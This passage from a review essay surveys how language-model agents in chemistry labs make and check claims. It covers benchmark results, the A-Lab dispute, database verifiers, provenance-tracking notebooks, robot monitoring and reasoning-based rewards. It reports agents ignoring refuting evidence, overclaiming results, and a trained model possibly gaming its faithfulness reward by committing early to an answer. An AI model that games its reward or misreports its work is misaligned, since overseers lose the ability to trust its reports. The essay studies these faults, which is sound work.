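Suppose the agent with the stock solution had thought a poor ligand and a half-strength stock equally likely. A 45% yield is about as probable in either case, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the odds stay about even. Repeating the yield measurement would not have helped, because results with a ratio of 1 don't change the odds. Measuring the leftover A would have been more useful. If finding only 0.05 mmol has a 4% chance with a poor ligand and an 80% chance with a weak stock (both figures are invented), that result lowers the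 odds of a poor ligand from even to 1 to 20.

Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ChemDeduce*, tested whether language models can find experiments that distinguish between candidate substances. In each run, a model has to identify an unknown sample, which is one of 200 pure substances. It starts with only a description of the sample's appearance and whether it is solid or liquid. Each round, it requests one experiment, such as adding a reagent or measuring how strongly a liquid sample bends light. The run ends when the model names a substance or after ten rounds.

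The laboratory is simulated. A second language model interprets each request, and the results come from chemical software and from records of how each substance behaves, which three experts reviewed. Each of the eight models attempted every substance three times, for a total of 4,800 runs. The last two columns below follow from the published figures:

| Model | Right answer | No answer in ten rounds | Wrong answer | Right, when it answered |
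|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.3% | 16.5% | 16.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 60.7% | 17.0% | 22.3% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.0% | 12.3% | 32.7% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.8% | 38.0% | 13.2% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.5% | 49.5% | 11.0% | 78% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.2% | 41.0% | 25.8% | 56% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.2% | 37.8% | 33.0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.8% | 60.2% | 16.0% | 60% |

Cai and colleagues rank the models by accuracy, the first column, but wrong answers matter more for silent errors, because anyone can see when a run ends without an answer. Ranking by wrong answers changes the order a lot. Kimi K3 comes last on accuracy, mostly because it often failed to finish, but it named the wrong substance no more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Averaged over the eight models, about one run in five ended with a wrong identification.

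Two annotators with chemistry backgrounds sorted the wrong answers by cause. On average across the models, 42.5% were premature, meaning the model named a substance before its results had ruled out plausible alternatives. In another 37.3%, the model misread a result or contradicted it. The stronger models' wrong answers were mostly premature, while misreading accounted for 58% of Kimi K3's.

An agent can run a series of sound experiments and still answer wrongly because it stops too soon. In one case, the sample was resorcinol, a benzene ring with two OH groups; phenol has only one. The model's tests showed that the sample was weakly acidic in water, turned blue-purple with iron(III) chloride, gave no bubbles with sodium bicarbonate and formed a white solid with bromine water. It interpreted each result correctly but concluded that the sample was "uniquely locked as phenol". Resorcinol gives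 the same colour with iron(III) chloride and the same white solid with bromine water, so those two results were about equally likely for either compound. Heating the crystals might have distinguished them, since phenol melts at about 41 °C and resorcinol at about 110 °C.

In a successful run, the sample was 2-propanol, and each test the model chose ruled out a group of candidates. A reagent for aldehydes and ketones gave no reaction. Another reagent turned the mixture cloudy after 5 to 10 minutes, which is typical of a secondary alcohol (one whose OH group is on a carbon attached to two other carbons). By then 2-propanol was already the model's leading candidate, but the model ran one more test before answering.

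The instructions probably made premature answers more common. Cai and colleagues argue that the ten-round limit put no explicit pressure on the models, because they were not told about it. However, the prompt told them to identify the sample "in as few rounds as possible", limited them to two sentences of reasoning per round and prohibited multi-step deliberation in the output. A laboratory would have little reason to impose such rules on an agent.

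When Cai and colleagues raised the limit for three of the weaker models from ten rounds of experiments to 20, accuracy rose and fewer runs ended without an answer. Raising it to 30 added little more. These figures may soon be out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at planning syntheses and might do better here too.

### Sound measurements and the A-Lab dispute

Even a well-chosen experiment can't correct a claim if the measurement is wrong, as with the air bubble in Coscientist's caffeine sample. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robots in research, recommends that laboratories record at each step whether the physical operation was completed and under what conditions. Otherwise the software may record that a sample reached 60 °C when the heater never switched on. The review also recommends linking each result to the sample's identity, the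 instrument's calibration and the raw data, so that someone can follow a single sample from start to finish.

The best-known dispute over an automated laboratory arose from how results were interpreted, so such records would not have prevented it. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. It did not use a language-model agent of today's kind, but it ran a similar loop. Software chose a recipe for a predicted material, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, a program identified the product, and the outcome guided the next attempt. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days.

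A group of chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the results and argued in 2024 that none of the materials was new. Much of their criticism concerned the automated analysis of X-ray diffraction. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The program compared the measured pattern with the pattern expected for the predicted material.

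The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal. In many real solids, two metals share the same positions at random, and the disordered version may be a compound that chemists already know. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar diffraction patterns, differing mainly in some weak peaks. A program that looks for the predicted pattern may therefore report a match for either version.

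Although the powder and its measured pattern were real, the analysis shared an assumption with the prediction it was supposed to test. A language-model agent could easily make the same mistake. If it assumes that its product is an ester and uses a program to score how well the spectrum fits that ester, it may get a good score with no indication that a ketone would fit equally well.

According to Zhu and Cai, the A-Lab team published a correction in January 2026 that revised its claims about novelty and synthesis outcomes. Zhu and Cai now cite the work as evidence that such a system can be integrated, not as a count of new materials, which seems the right way to use it.

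The dispute partly supports the optimistic reply, since other chemists did find the problem. But the correction came more than two years after the original report, while the laboratory's software had to choose its next recipe straight away. By the definition used here, the errors were silent when the software made those choices.

Speed makes this harder for people. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab now completes its cycle roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still refine the machines and decide what to test next, but if their number stays the same, each result gets far less of their attention.

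An independent reference, such as the pure dye that Liu and colleagues made to check their agent's identification, can catch errors of interpretation. But it takes extra work and requires obtaining the compound by another route, which is often difficult for a material that nobody has made before.

### Do agents change their minds?

Even a decisive result is useless if the agent ignores it. The largest study of this is the one by Ríos-García and colleagues, whose more than 25,000 runs paired GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B with two scaffolds. The eight domains fall into three groups:

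- In four domains the agent follows a known workflow. It simulates molecules, builds models of catalyst surfaces, trains a program to predict the energies of materials, or operates an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine tip.
- In retrosynthesis the agent searches for a route within limits on cost and number of steps.
- In three domains the agent has to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the metal ions in a solution, or the layout of a circuit of resistors.

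The best agents scored nearly full marks on workflow tasks that came with detailed guidance. None reached 60% on the hardest versions of the tasks that involved identifying ions and molecular structures.

Ríos-García and colleagues analysed the reasoning in 626 traces from the ReAct runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the parts of each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, and linked related parts, such as a hypothesis and the test that addressed it. The team then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns such as untested claims, which were hypotheses with no link to a test, and ignored evidence, which was any result that informed nothing later.

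Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and made claims without testing them in 53%. In 71% of traces, the agent never revised a hypothesis, and in 26% it revised one because evidence had refuted it. Agents ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in 7% of traces.

### The ester that stayed

In the clearest example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a molecule from its spectra and suspected an isopropyl ester. Proton NMR shows groups of hydrogen atoms as separate signals. A signal's size gives the number of hydrogens in the group, and the way it splits into lines gives the number of neighboring hydrogens.

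The agent simulated the spectrum of its candidate. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogens at 1.46 ppm, the unit of position in such a spectrum. The measured spectrum had one at 1.43 ppm, but from only three hydrogens. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, explaining that simulations "are approximations and can have errors".

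That explanation could account for a small difference in position, but not for the number of hydrogens, because the two equivalent methyl groups in an isopropyl group always contain six. One of the signals the agent listed as support also counted against the ester. It was a quartet, a signal split into four lines, which normally means three neighbouring hydrogens. The matching hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six neighbours and should give seven lines.

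Here the experiment tested the claim with a sound measurement, and the agent drew the right conclusion before reversing it.

In another run, the same model asked a tool for possible structures with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ and received 20, one of which was correct. It said it would go through them, but instead began to guess structures one at a time. The first guess, methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, has only 16 carbon atoms, so the formula alone ruled it out. DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965, handled the same sort of problem by generating candidate structures and then eliminating those that did not fit the data, the step that the agent skipped.

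### How much weight the percentages can bear

Ignored evidence was most common in workflow tasks, where agents often succeeded anyway. It appeared in 82% of traces from those tasks, compared with 60% where the agent had to work out something hidden. The labelling rules may explain part of this difference. Under them, every tool result counted as evidence, apparently including routine ones that need no response, such as a message that a file had been saved.

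The 68% is also the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of results that went unused, so longer runs have more chances to be counted. An agent that used each result 95% of the time would still leave at least one unused in 64% of runs with 20 results (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The figures for the three models also suggest that the measure is a poor guide to quality:

| Share of traces with | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
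|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| An untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| A hypothesis revised after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| No revised hypothesis at all | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and also had the highest rate of ignored evidence, perhaps because it made more tool calls and so had more results to ignore. Another passage in the paper gives quite different figures, including revision after refutation in only 4% of Claude's traces and 1% of GPT-4o's. The table's figures fit the overall averages much better, so they are probably correct.

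The 26% revision rate is hard to interpret by itself, because an agent that starts with a correct hypothesis has nothing to revise, so it helps to compare it with how often agents left a contradiction unresolved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised after refutation in 41% of traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. Some traces may contain both, but it looks as though this model revised more often than not when a result contradicted its hypothesis, while GPT-4o did so slightly less than half the time.

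One of the three language models under study also labelled the traces. Three experts reviewed a sample of 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of its labels. However, ignored evidence and untested claims are defined by missing links, and checking the labels that are present may not reveal a link the model failed to draw. The model was instructed to leave out any link it was uncertain about. It also worked through each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss a link when the agent used a result much later. These missing links would make the reasoning look worse than it was.

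Some "untested" claims also had evidence behind them. In the paper's example, an agent inferred from an NMR signal that a molecule contained an acetyl group, then requested a mass spectrum. The signal was evidence for the claim, but the agent should still have tested it. A methyl group attached directly to the benzene ring can give a similar signal, and a molecule's mass can't distinguish two structures with the same formula.

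People labelled a separate set of 773 traces by hand, using different categories, and their counts are less one-sided. The agents checked their work fairly often but seldom backtracked. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o together, the labellers marked 1,433 attempts at validation and 276 places where validation was missing, but also 973 instances of wrong reasoning and only 176 triggers for backtracking.

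All three models are now old, and Ríos-García and colleagues used deliberately simple scaffolds. When a run became too long for the context window, the software cut earlier tool results to 100 characters, so an agent in a very long run may have ignored evidence that it could no longer read. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026. The ester and similar cases are still good evidence that an agent can recognise a refutation and carry on regardless, a behaviour that *Crucible* also found in several newer models.

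### Starting from an earlier run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a good or bad start determines how a run ends. They saved traces from successful and failed runs of the same tasks, choosing tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time. They then placed either the first one or two steps of a trace, or all but the last one or two, in a new agent's history and let the agent continue. The software reran the tool calls in those steps, so the results in the history were real. They did not tell the agent that the steps came from another run.

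On the task of training a program to predict material energies, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate above its usual level. Steps from failed runs did little damage, and the success rate stayed at 40% or above.

The results were very different when agents had to identify ions and molecular structures. A few steps from a successful run did not help, and agents improved only when they received almost all of it. Receiving a nearly complete failed run cut their success rate to 12% or less. The new agent had most of the earlier run's measurements, but it also had the earlier agent's interpretation of them, which it rarely rejected.

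This is some of the best evidence that experiments do not automatically correct an agent, because the results were already in the history and the agent was free to ask for more. It also bears on the argument's second premise, that later steps depend on earlier claims. However, the ion task provides a limited volume of sample, and repeating a failed run's tool calls would use up much of it, so some of the new agents may have had too little left to test another idea. A shortage of sample would not explain the similar drop for molecular structures, where the agent requests spectra.

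When an investigation stalls, a chemist might want to give a fresh agent the measurements without the old interpretation. Ríos-García and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest it would be worth trying.

### What repeated runs add

Ríos-García and colleagues also calculated the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. When the task was to identify ions or molecular structures, this chance fell below 0.05 once *k* reached 4 to 6. Giving the agent early steps from a successful run hardly changed the result.

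The steep fall in the chance of succeeding on every attempt sounds worse than it is, because it mostly reflects the agents' middling success rates. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*ᵏ. An agent that is right 60% of the time therefore has about a 5% chance of being right six times in a row (0.6⁶). The experiment also used tasks with mixed outcomes, which excluded any task that an agent always solved.

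Inconsistent answers can be useful. If six runs on the same sample name four different ions, a chemist knows that something is wrong and can look closer. An agent is more dangerous when it gives the same wrong answer every time, as the coding agents in *Confident and Wrong* often did. Repeating a run takes few resources when the data already exist, but it uses material and instrument time when each run needs new experiments.

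### At a physical bench

Most of this evidence comes from simulated laboratories, for practical reasons. *ChemWorld* (2026), which describes another simulated laboratory, notes that physical laboratories give direct evidence, but samples, instrument access and turnaround times limit how often anyone can repeat an experiment under matched conditions.

A simulated laboratory probably makes it easier for an agent to revise its hypothesis in one respect, because the results are clean. At a real bench, a surprising result might come from a contaminated flask, an old reagent or a drifting instrument, so the agent always has a plausible reason to dismiss it. Sometimes that reason is correct, as with the failed transfers that Liu and colleagues' agent flagged. An agent that abandoned its hypothesis after every odd reading would be as unreliable as one that never did. A sensible agent would repeat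 the measurement or run a control before deciding whether to dismiss the result, which again requires it to choose the right experiment.

Ríos-García and colleagues tested agents on a real atomic force microscope. When the task specified every setting, the best combination of model and scaffold got full marks. When the task stated only the objective, and the agent had to choose what to scan and derive a mathematical relationship from the measurements, the highest score was 0.27. Zhu and Cai draw a similar lesson from a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, which found that agents good at answering questions about a field were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

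*LabApprentice* (2026) describes a robot-arm system in which the agent records a claim, an instrument reading and a verdict for each experimental step. In one task, it has to heat a sample to 45 °C and hold it there for five minutes, which a thermometer can check directly. But the reading would be the same if the beaker held the wrong liquid. From such records, a reader can see which claims the agent tested but still has to work out which ones it assumed.

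The studies so far mostly observe whether agents revise. A more controlled test would give an agent the same instructions and history each time, change only the result of one experiment, and check whether the next step changes as it should. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for robotic laboratories, describes a similar test called AsgardBench, which gives agents a common instruction in a simulator where the right action depends on what they observe. A chemical version could include results that refute the agent's hypothesis, results that merely look odd, and results that fit two hypotheses equally well, and check that the agent responds differently to each.

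## Ways to catch or prevent unsupported claims

Experiments miss many of an agent's mistakes, so developers have tried to catch unsupported claims earlier. A program can check a claim as soon as a model writes it, a laboratory notebook can record where each number came from, and a camera can monitor how a robot handles liquids. Training can also make a model less likely to invent things.

### Checking claims against databases

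Polat and colleagues built a verifier for facts about named substances, such as the formula of a drug or the formation energy of a crystal (the energy change when it forms from its elements). They put 528 questions to four models, and the verifier handled each answer as follows:

1. Text-matching rules pick out formulas, SMILES strings, crystal symmetries and property values, and attach each one to the nearest named substance.
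2. The program checks the notation, then looks up the substance in a database such as PubChem, then looks for a tabulated value of the property. It stops at the first check that can decide the claim.
3. A formula has to match the reference exactly, while a formation energy may differ by 0.15 eV per atom or 25%.
4. If a claim fails, the program gives the model the reference value and has it answer again. If the claim passes, the answer stands.

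The notation check settled 40.9% of the checkable claims, database identity lookups settled 48.7%, and property tables settled 10.4%. The design also allowed a new quantum chemistry calculation as a last resort, but no claim in the final test needed one.

Without the verifier, the models made no mistakes on the formulas of well-known compounds but got 58% wrong for the most recently catalogued ones. The verifier cut wrong formulas from 22% to 4% of the answers that gave one. Nearly all of the benefit went to the two models that anyone can download:

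| Model | Wrong formulas without the verifier | Wrong formulas with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |

An alternative is to look up every substance before the model answers. Polat and colleagues report that 25% of answers from their method were counted as wrong or as giving no formula, compared with 43% when the model had the facts in advance. But much of that difference comes from how the answers were phrased. In 65% of the answers counted as giving no formula, the correct formula was in the text, but the extraction rules could not link it to the substance.

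A simpler version of the alternative, described in the paper's supplement, did better than either. A program looked up each compound in PubChem and put the result in the prompt. Only 4.8% of the answers lacked a readable formula, and 0.2% of the rest were wrong. The test favoured this approach because PubChem contained every compound and supplied the reference answers. Still, when a task is known to require a compound's formula, an agent should probably look it up.

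Automatic lookup found only about a fifth of the crystals, and it sometimes returned the most stable form of a substance instead of the one in the question. A verifier is also more useful when nobody can predict which facts a model will mention.

### Why detection is the bottleneck

Polat and colleagues describe the effect of their verifier with a short formula. Let *e*₀ be the share of claims that are wrong at first, *d* the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags, and *r* the share of flagged wrong claims that the model then corrects. The verifier also flags a share *f* of the correct claims, and the model spoils a share *b* of those when it answers again. The share of wrong claims afterwards is

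*e*₁ = *e*₀(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *e*₀)*fb*.

For molecular formulas, *e*₀ was 0.22, *d* was 0.82 and *r* was 0.97. Without the second term, which is small here, these values give 4.5%, close to the measured 4%.

Depending on the kind of claim, the verifier detected 19 to 94% of errors, and repair corrected 80 to 97% of those detected. Detection was lowest for formation energies, whose error rate fell only from 31% to 24%. If the verifier had flagged 82% of those errors, the error rate would have fallen to about 11%, even if repair had corrected only 80% of the flagged errors.

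The verifier missed some errors for trivial reasons. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 50% of its formulas wrong, and the verifier caught almost none of these errors because the model wrote the numbers as subscript characters, which the extraction rules could not read. A verifier like this reports no problem when it has checked nothing, so its users need to know how many claims it was able to read.

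Detecting more errors did not help without a reference value. Polat and colleagues added a second detector that asked the model the same question eight times and flagged the answer if the eight responses disagreed. Detection of wrong formation energies rose to about 95% where the program could read the values, but accuracy did not improve. The detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values and could not supply the correct value, so only 46% of the repeated answers were correct. Asking models to criticise their own answers without tools made formation energies less accurate, spoiling 55 correct answers and fixing 35 wrong ones.

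Repair was easy in these tests because a database held the answer and the models usually accepted it. It may be harder when models interpret experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, submitted its isopropyl ester after ruling it out. Many laboratory claims also have no entry in any public database. A verifier could check "the stock is 0.50 M" only if the laboratory kept an accurate, machine-readable inventory.

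Checking values against the wrong kind of reference can also produce false alarms. The verifier flagged 116 band gaps (a property that determines how a material conducts electricity and absorbs light), but 107 were correct experimental values. The database held calculated band gaps, which tend to be 1 to 2 eV too low. Automatic correction would have replaced measured values with less accurate calculated ones, so Polat and colleagues recommend accepting a value that matches either kind of reference.

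### Corrected facts and unchanged answers

Polat and colleagues also tested whether getting the facts right improved the results. They wrote 52 tasks, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula, whose answers depended on a fact the verifier could check. Without the verifier, a wrong fact carried through to the final answer in 9% of attempts. This is one of the few direct measurements of error propagation in chemistry, although the chains were only a step or two long.

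The verifier did not reduce these errors. Without it, 83% of answers were correct, and with it, 80% were, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of its flags concerned incidental remarks, and only two of the 205 audited had any bearing on the answer. It fixed 28% of the errors that had carried through, but the extra round of writing made 8% of the correct answers wrong.

They then extended the program so that it calculated the final quantity from the verified fact and corrected the model if its answer differed. Accuracy rose to 90%. Almost all of the gain came from Qwen3-235B, which went from 73% to 100%, while the other three models changed by four points or less. The program was now doing the whole task itself, which is possible when the task is to calculate a molar mass but not when it is to choose a ligand.

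The first version of the verifier treated all claims alike, whether or not anything depended on them. It could have a high repair rate, in terms of the earlier model of long runs, for the claims it covered and still miss the ones the agent's decision depended on. One way to improve it would be to trace the decision back to the numbers that went into it and check those first.

### Recording where a value came from

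Tracing a decision back requires a record of where each number came from, and most laboratories don't keep one. In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) examined a materials laboratory where people and language-model agents use the same electronic notebook. They traced 26 stored values from six studies that people had recorded. When they extracted the values again from the attached files, 13 matched the stored values and four differed. They couldn't extract the other nine from any attached file.

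Losing track of a number's source is a problem that predates agents and also affects them. For example, one coating had a recorded thickness of 319.4 metres. Another had a hardness of 14.1 GPa, but its file gave 8.97 GPa, and it was unclear from the notebook whether someone had changed the file, the software or the choice of test points.

In two further studies, agents had carefully named the source file for each reported number, but in free text. They stored no results in the notebook's table of values, where a program could have checked them. Penkov and Shen redesigned the notebook so that every stored value has one of four labels:

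| Label | Where the value came from |
|---|---|
| Reader | A program extracted it from a stored file, and the notebook records the file, the program and its version |
| Derived | The server calculated it from other stored values with a registered formula |
| Manual | Someone typed it in or changed an extracted value |
| Unknown | The notebook has no source for it |

The notebook's most useful feature for tracking propagation is that it marks a result as not fully reproducible from the raw files if any input is Manual or Unknown. Suppose the notebook had a formula for dispensing volumes, and the agent in the stock-solution example entered 0.50 M without a source. The notebook would label the concentration Unknown and mark the 2.0 mL calculated from it, whereas an ordinary calculator would give the volume with no mark. A supervisor or a robot could then act on the mark.

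In tests of the new design, agents recorded two studies, one on thin layers of cobalt and carbon and one on how a coating wears. They stored 46 values, 45 from files and one from a formula. The notebook repeated every extraction and calculation and got the same results. A separate script, which did not use the notebook's own extraction programs, closely reproduced 44 values and came within about 10% of the other two. However, the instructions required every value to come from a file or a formula, so the tests don't show how often agents would leave a value without a source if this were not required.

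A well-documented value can still be misleading. The measured height of the coating ranged from 230 to 770 nanometres depending on where the analyst placed two rectangles on an image. The notebook stores the chosen rectangles, so it reproduces the same height every time, even if the analyst placed them badly.

The labels also don't separate measurements from predictions. In the study of thin layers, the thicknesses came from fitting a theoretical model to X-ray data, yet they have the same Reader label as values taken straight from an instrument. A predicted yield saved in a file would presumably get that label too. The system in *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026), which collects materials data from published articles, partly solves this by logging whether each value came from the text, a calculation or a graph. An agent's notebook could similarly distinguish measured, predicted and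 remembered values.

A stricter approach is to ban numbers without a source. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes a system for factories in which any important number must come from a program, and a second agent checks that each number in the final recommendation traces to a particular output. This rule would have stopped the agent in *Crucible* that estimated an energy from memory after its calculations failed. It might not stop a guess that an agent first put through a calculator, because the result would then be a program's output.

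### Who keeps the record

An agent's own record of its work is one more set of claims to check. For this reason, *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that keeps two records. The software logs the agent's actions and the files they touch, and the agent has no tool for writing to this log. The agent explains its reasoning in a separate notebook, where it can add entries but not erase them.

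Brueckner and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the assistant, designed it this way after testing nine leading models on scientific requests. Overclaiming was the most common fault, appearing in 31.4% of the assessments. The log makes some overclaims easy to expose, such as a report of an analysis that never ran, but it can't show that a conclusion follows from the analyses it records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, similarly argues that a useful record has to connect what the agent did with the evidence for what it concluded.

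The reasons for a step are harder to record than the step itself. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives an example where an agent makes the same check in two runs, once as part of a routine plan and once because an error message suggested it. The saved records are identical, so nobody can reliably work out the reason afterwards, and the software has to capture it at the time. Li, Mi and colleagues partly do this in ARCHE, their system for studying reaction mechanisms, which keeps separate records of the hypothesis, plan, execution and result. This helps a reader tell an unsupported hypothesis from a failed calculation. But the reason a model writes down may not be the one that led to the step.

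### Watching the bench

Even perfect records of an agent's reasoning would not show that a pipette had drawn up air. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) added two checks to the OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot that Coscientist also controlled. One check happens before the run, like ARCHE's two-stage plan review, and the other happens during it.

Before the run, a language model checks the protocol's code against 22 written rules for laboratory tests. One of them requires a fresh pipette tip between a DNA sample and the control that should contain no DNA. The test set had 24 protocols, mostly for biology, and 13 of them contained a planted error. All five language models that Setty and colleagues tried caught all 13 errors. The models also flagged two protocols from the robot maker's tutorials that were supposed to be correct but reused tips wrongly.

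The models caught every planted error with or without the rules, so the rules mainly reduced false alarms. On the nine correct protocols, the models raised one to three false alarms with the rules and three to eight without them. An ordinary program that searched the code for patterns missed five errors, mostly because it could not follow how one part of the code affected another.

Each planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the perfect score is little evidence about errors that no rule covers. New rules are easy to add, though. A rule requiring every stock concentration to come from a label or an inventory could have caught the agent's assumption in the stock-solution example before the pump ran.

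During the run, a camera photographs the pipette tip at four moments in each transfer, and a statistical model trained only on normal transfers flags transfers that look unusual. In a test on recorded images, the model caught 23 of 36 planted failures and raised false alarms on six of ten normal transfers. Partial deliveries were easier to catch when more liquid stayed in the tip. The model caught only one of six air bubbles.

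In the full system, a model that can interpret images looks at the unusual transfers and decides whether to pause the robot. Setty and colleagues tested this live, with five runs for each kind of failure. They also tried a more expensive setting in which the image model examined every transfer after the first six, which served for calibration:

| Planted failure | Caught, unusual transfers only | Caught, every transfer |
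|---|---|---|
| Partial delivery, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial delivery, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial delivery, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing tip | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |

The result for water is a serious limitation for chemistry, where many solvents and reagents are colourless. Setty and colleagues suggest a second camera above the plate to measure how much liquid arrived. The robot was also slow to stop, taking about 13 seconds after the failed transfer. If the protocol uses one tip for several wells, the next well may already have received the wrong liquid by then.

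In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied failures of robot arms, such as dropped glassware and skipped steps. They built a simulated laboratory to produce such failures, and used more than 20,000 recorded movements to train a model that detects a failure, identifies when it happened and suggests a correction. In familiar scenes, the model correctly determined whether a failure had occurred 90.8% of the time, compared with 52.3% for GPT-5.4. Its accuracy fell to 71.0% with new objects in new surroundings.

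They then had this model supervise two robot-control systems. Success rates rose in all eight combinations of task and system, by 4 to 16 percentage points:

| Task and control system | Alone | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object, OpenVLA | 76% | 84% |
| Put it down, OpenVLA | 48% | 52% |
| Pour, OpenVLA | 16% | 28% |
| Open a drying oven, OpenVLA | 28% | 40% |
| Close a drying oven, OpenVLA | 12% | 20% |
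| Pick up an object, ACT | 64% | 68% |
| Put it down, ACT | 52% | 60% |
| Pour, ACT | 32% | 48% |

With 25 trials in each case, each gain is one to four extra successes. No single gain is convincing, but eight improvements out of eight would be unlikely if the supervisor had no effect. The average success rate across all eight cases rose from 41% to 50%, which is still far too low for unattended work. The supervisor learned only from simulated images, so it may do worse with real glassware.

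In *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), software checks that each command is well formed, fits the current stage of the procedure and is physically feasible before a real robot arm carries it out. For example, it won't let the arm pick up a pH meter while holding a test tube. The agent also saves lessons from earlier runs, and when it adjusted the pH of solutions, it finished 48.2% faster and had 60.0% fewer actions blocked. Fewer blocked actions suggest that the agent proposed better ones, but they don't show how many bad actions the software missed.

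These checks, like the limits on the agent that Liu and colleagues connected to an instrument, mostly cover operations rather than chemistry. Even a perfect camera would have shown nothing wrong in the stock-solution example.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it write many responses and making the ones with higher rewards more likely. If only the answer earns a reward, the expected reward is

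*J* = E[*r*(*A*, *y*)],

where *A* is the model's answer, *y* is the correct one and *r* is the reward. The reasoning does not appear anywhere in the formula. Two traces that end in the correct structure of aspirin therefore earn the same reward, even if one of them invents an amide along the way. Li, Ren and colleagues put this more generally: two models that give the same answers equally often get the same expected reward, however much their reasoning differs.

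This argument applies only to traces with the same answer. If inventing groups often led to wrong molecules, a reward for correct answers would discourage it indirectly. In Chem-R, the answers hardly depended on the named groups, so this effect was weak. A false claim that ruins an agent's result would lower a reward for good results, but only if someone can tell that the result is bad. In the stock-solution example, nobody could tell from the yield.

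Li, Ren and colleagues therefore continued Chem-R's training with a reward that also depends on the reasoning. The full reward is

*R* = 0.1*F* + 0.4*CA* + 0.4(1 − *H*/100) + 0.2*G*.

*F* is the reward for using the right format, and *A* is the score for the answer. *C* is 1 if the program finds no fabricated claim in the reasoning and 0 otherwise, so a single fabrication cancels the reward for a correct answer. *H* is the overall hallucination score. *G* is the reward for naming groups that are present, which stops the model from avoiding errors by making no claims.

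The table applies this reward to the earlier aspirin example, in which the model correctly names an acid, an ester and a benzene ring. It assumes that the format is right, that there are no other errors, and that all the named features count towards *G*:

| Part of the reward | No fabrication | With an invented amide |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correct answer | 0.40 | 0 |
| Low hallucination score | 0.40 | 0.38 |
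| Groups that are really there | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1.14 | 0.66 |

The new model, Chem-R-Faithful, was trained on 80,000 examples that did not overlap with the test questions. It fabricated 4.3% of its claims, compared with 22.6% for Chem-R, with no measurable loss of task performance. The program found no fabrication in about 84 to 91% of its traces, depending on the type of task.

The model may have achieved this partly through a shortcut. The complete answer appeared within the reasoning in 22% of its traces, up from 14%. Li, Ren and colleagues suggest that the model may commit to a structure early and then describe it. Its claims would then pass the check easily without being reasons for choosing the molecule, because the program accepts a group as supported if it appears in the model's own answer.

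The result also calls for caution because the same program supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the model may have learned to avoid only the errors that this program detects. In addition, the result comes from one training run of one small model. Removing the invented groups mainly helps people and later steps that might rely on the reasoning, since the groups had little effect on Chem-R's answers.

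Training agents this way to run experiments is harder, because no simple rule decides whether they had enough evidence to stop. Cai and colleagues wrote instructions for a language model to score this reasoning separately from the answer. The model must give a low score to a correct identification if the agent guessed it or if the agent's evidence could not rule out similar substances. A developer could use these scores as a training reward, but the agent would then also learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

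Another option is to train a small model on the outputs of a larger system that uses chemical tools. Gaudeau, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Chemical Reasoning through Tool-Calling Agentic Workflow*, report that smaller models trained this way still perform well. Their abstract does not give the rate of unsupported claims. That rate could rise if a small model learned to imitate the style of tool-based answers without calling the tools.

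### Better models or better checks?

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that changes to the scaffold alone can't fix the poor reasoning they observed, and that developers have to train models to reason better. Their main evidence is that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5%.

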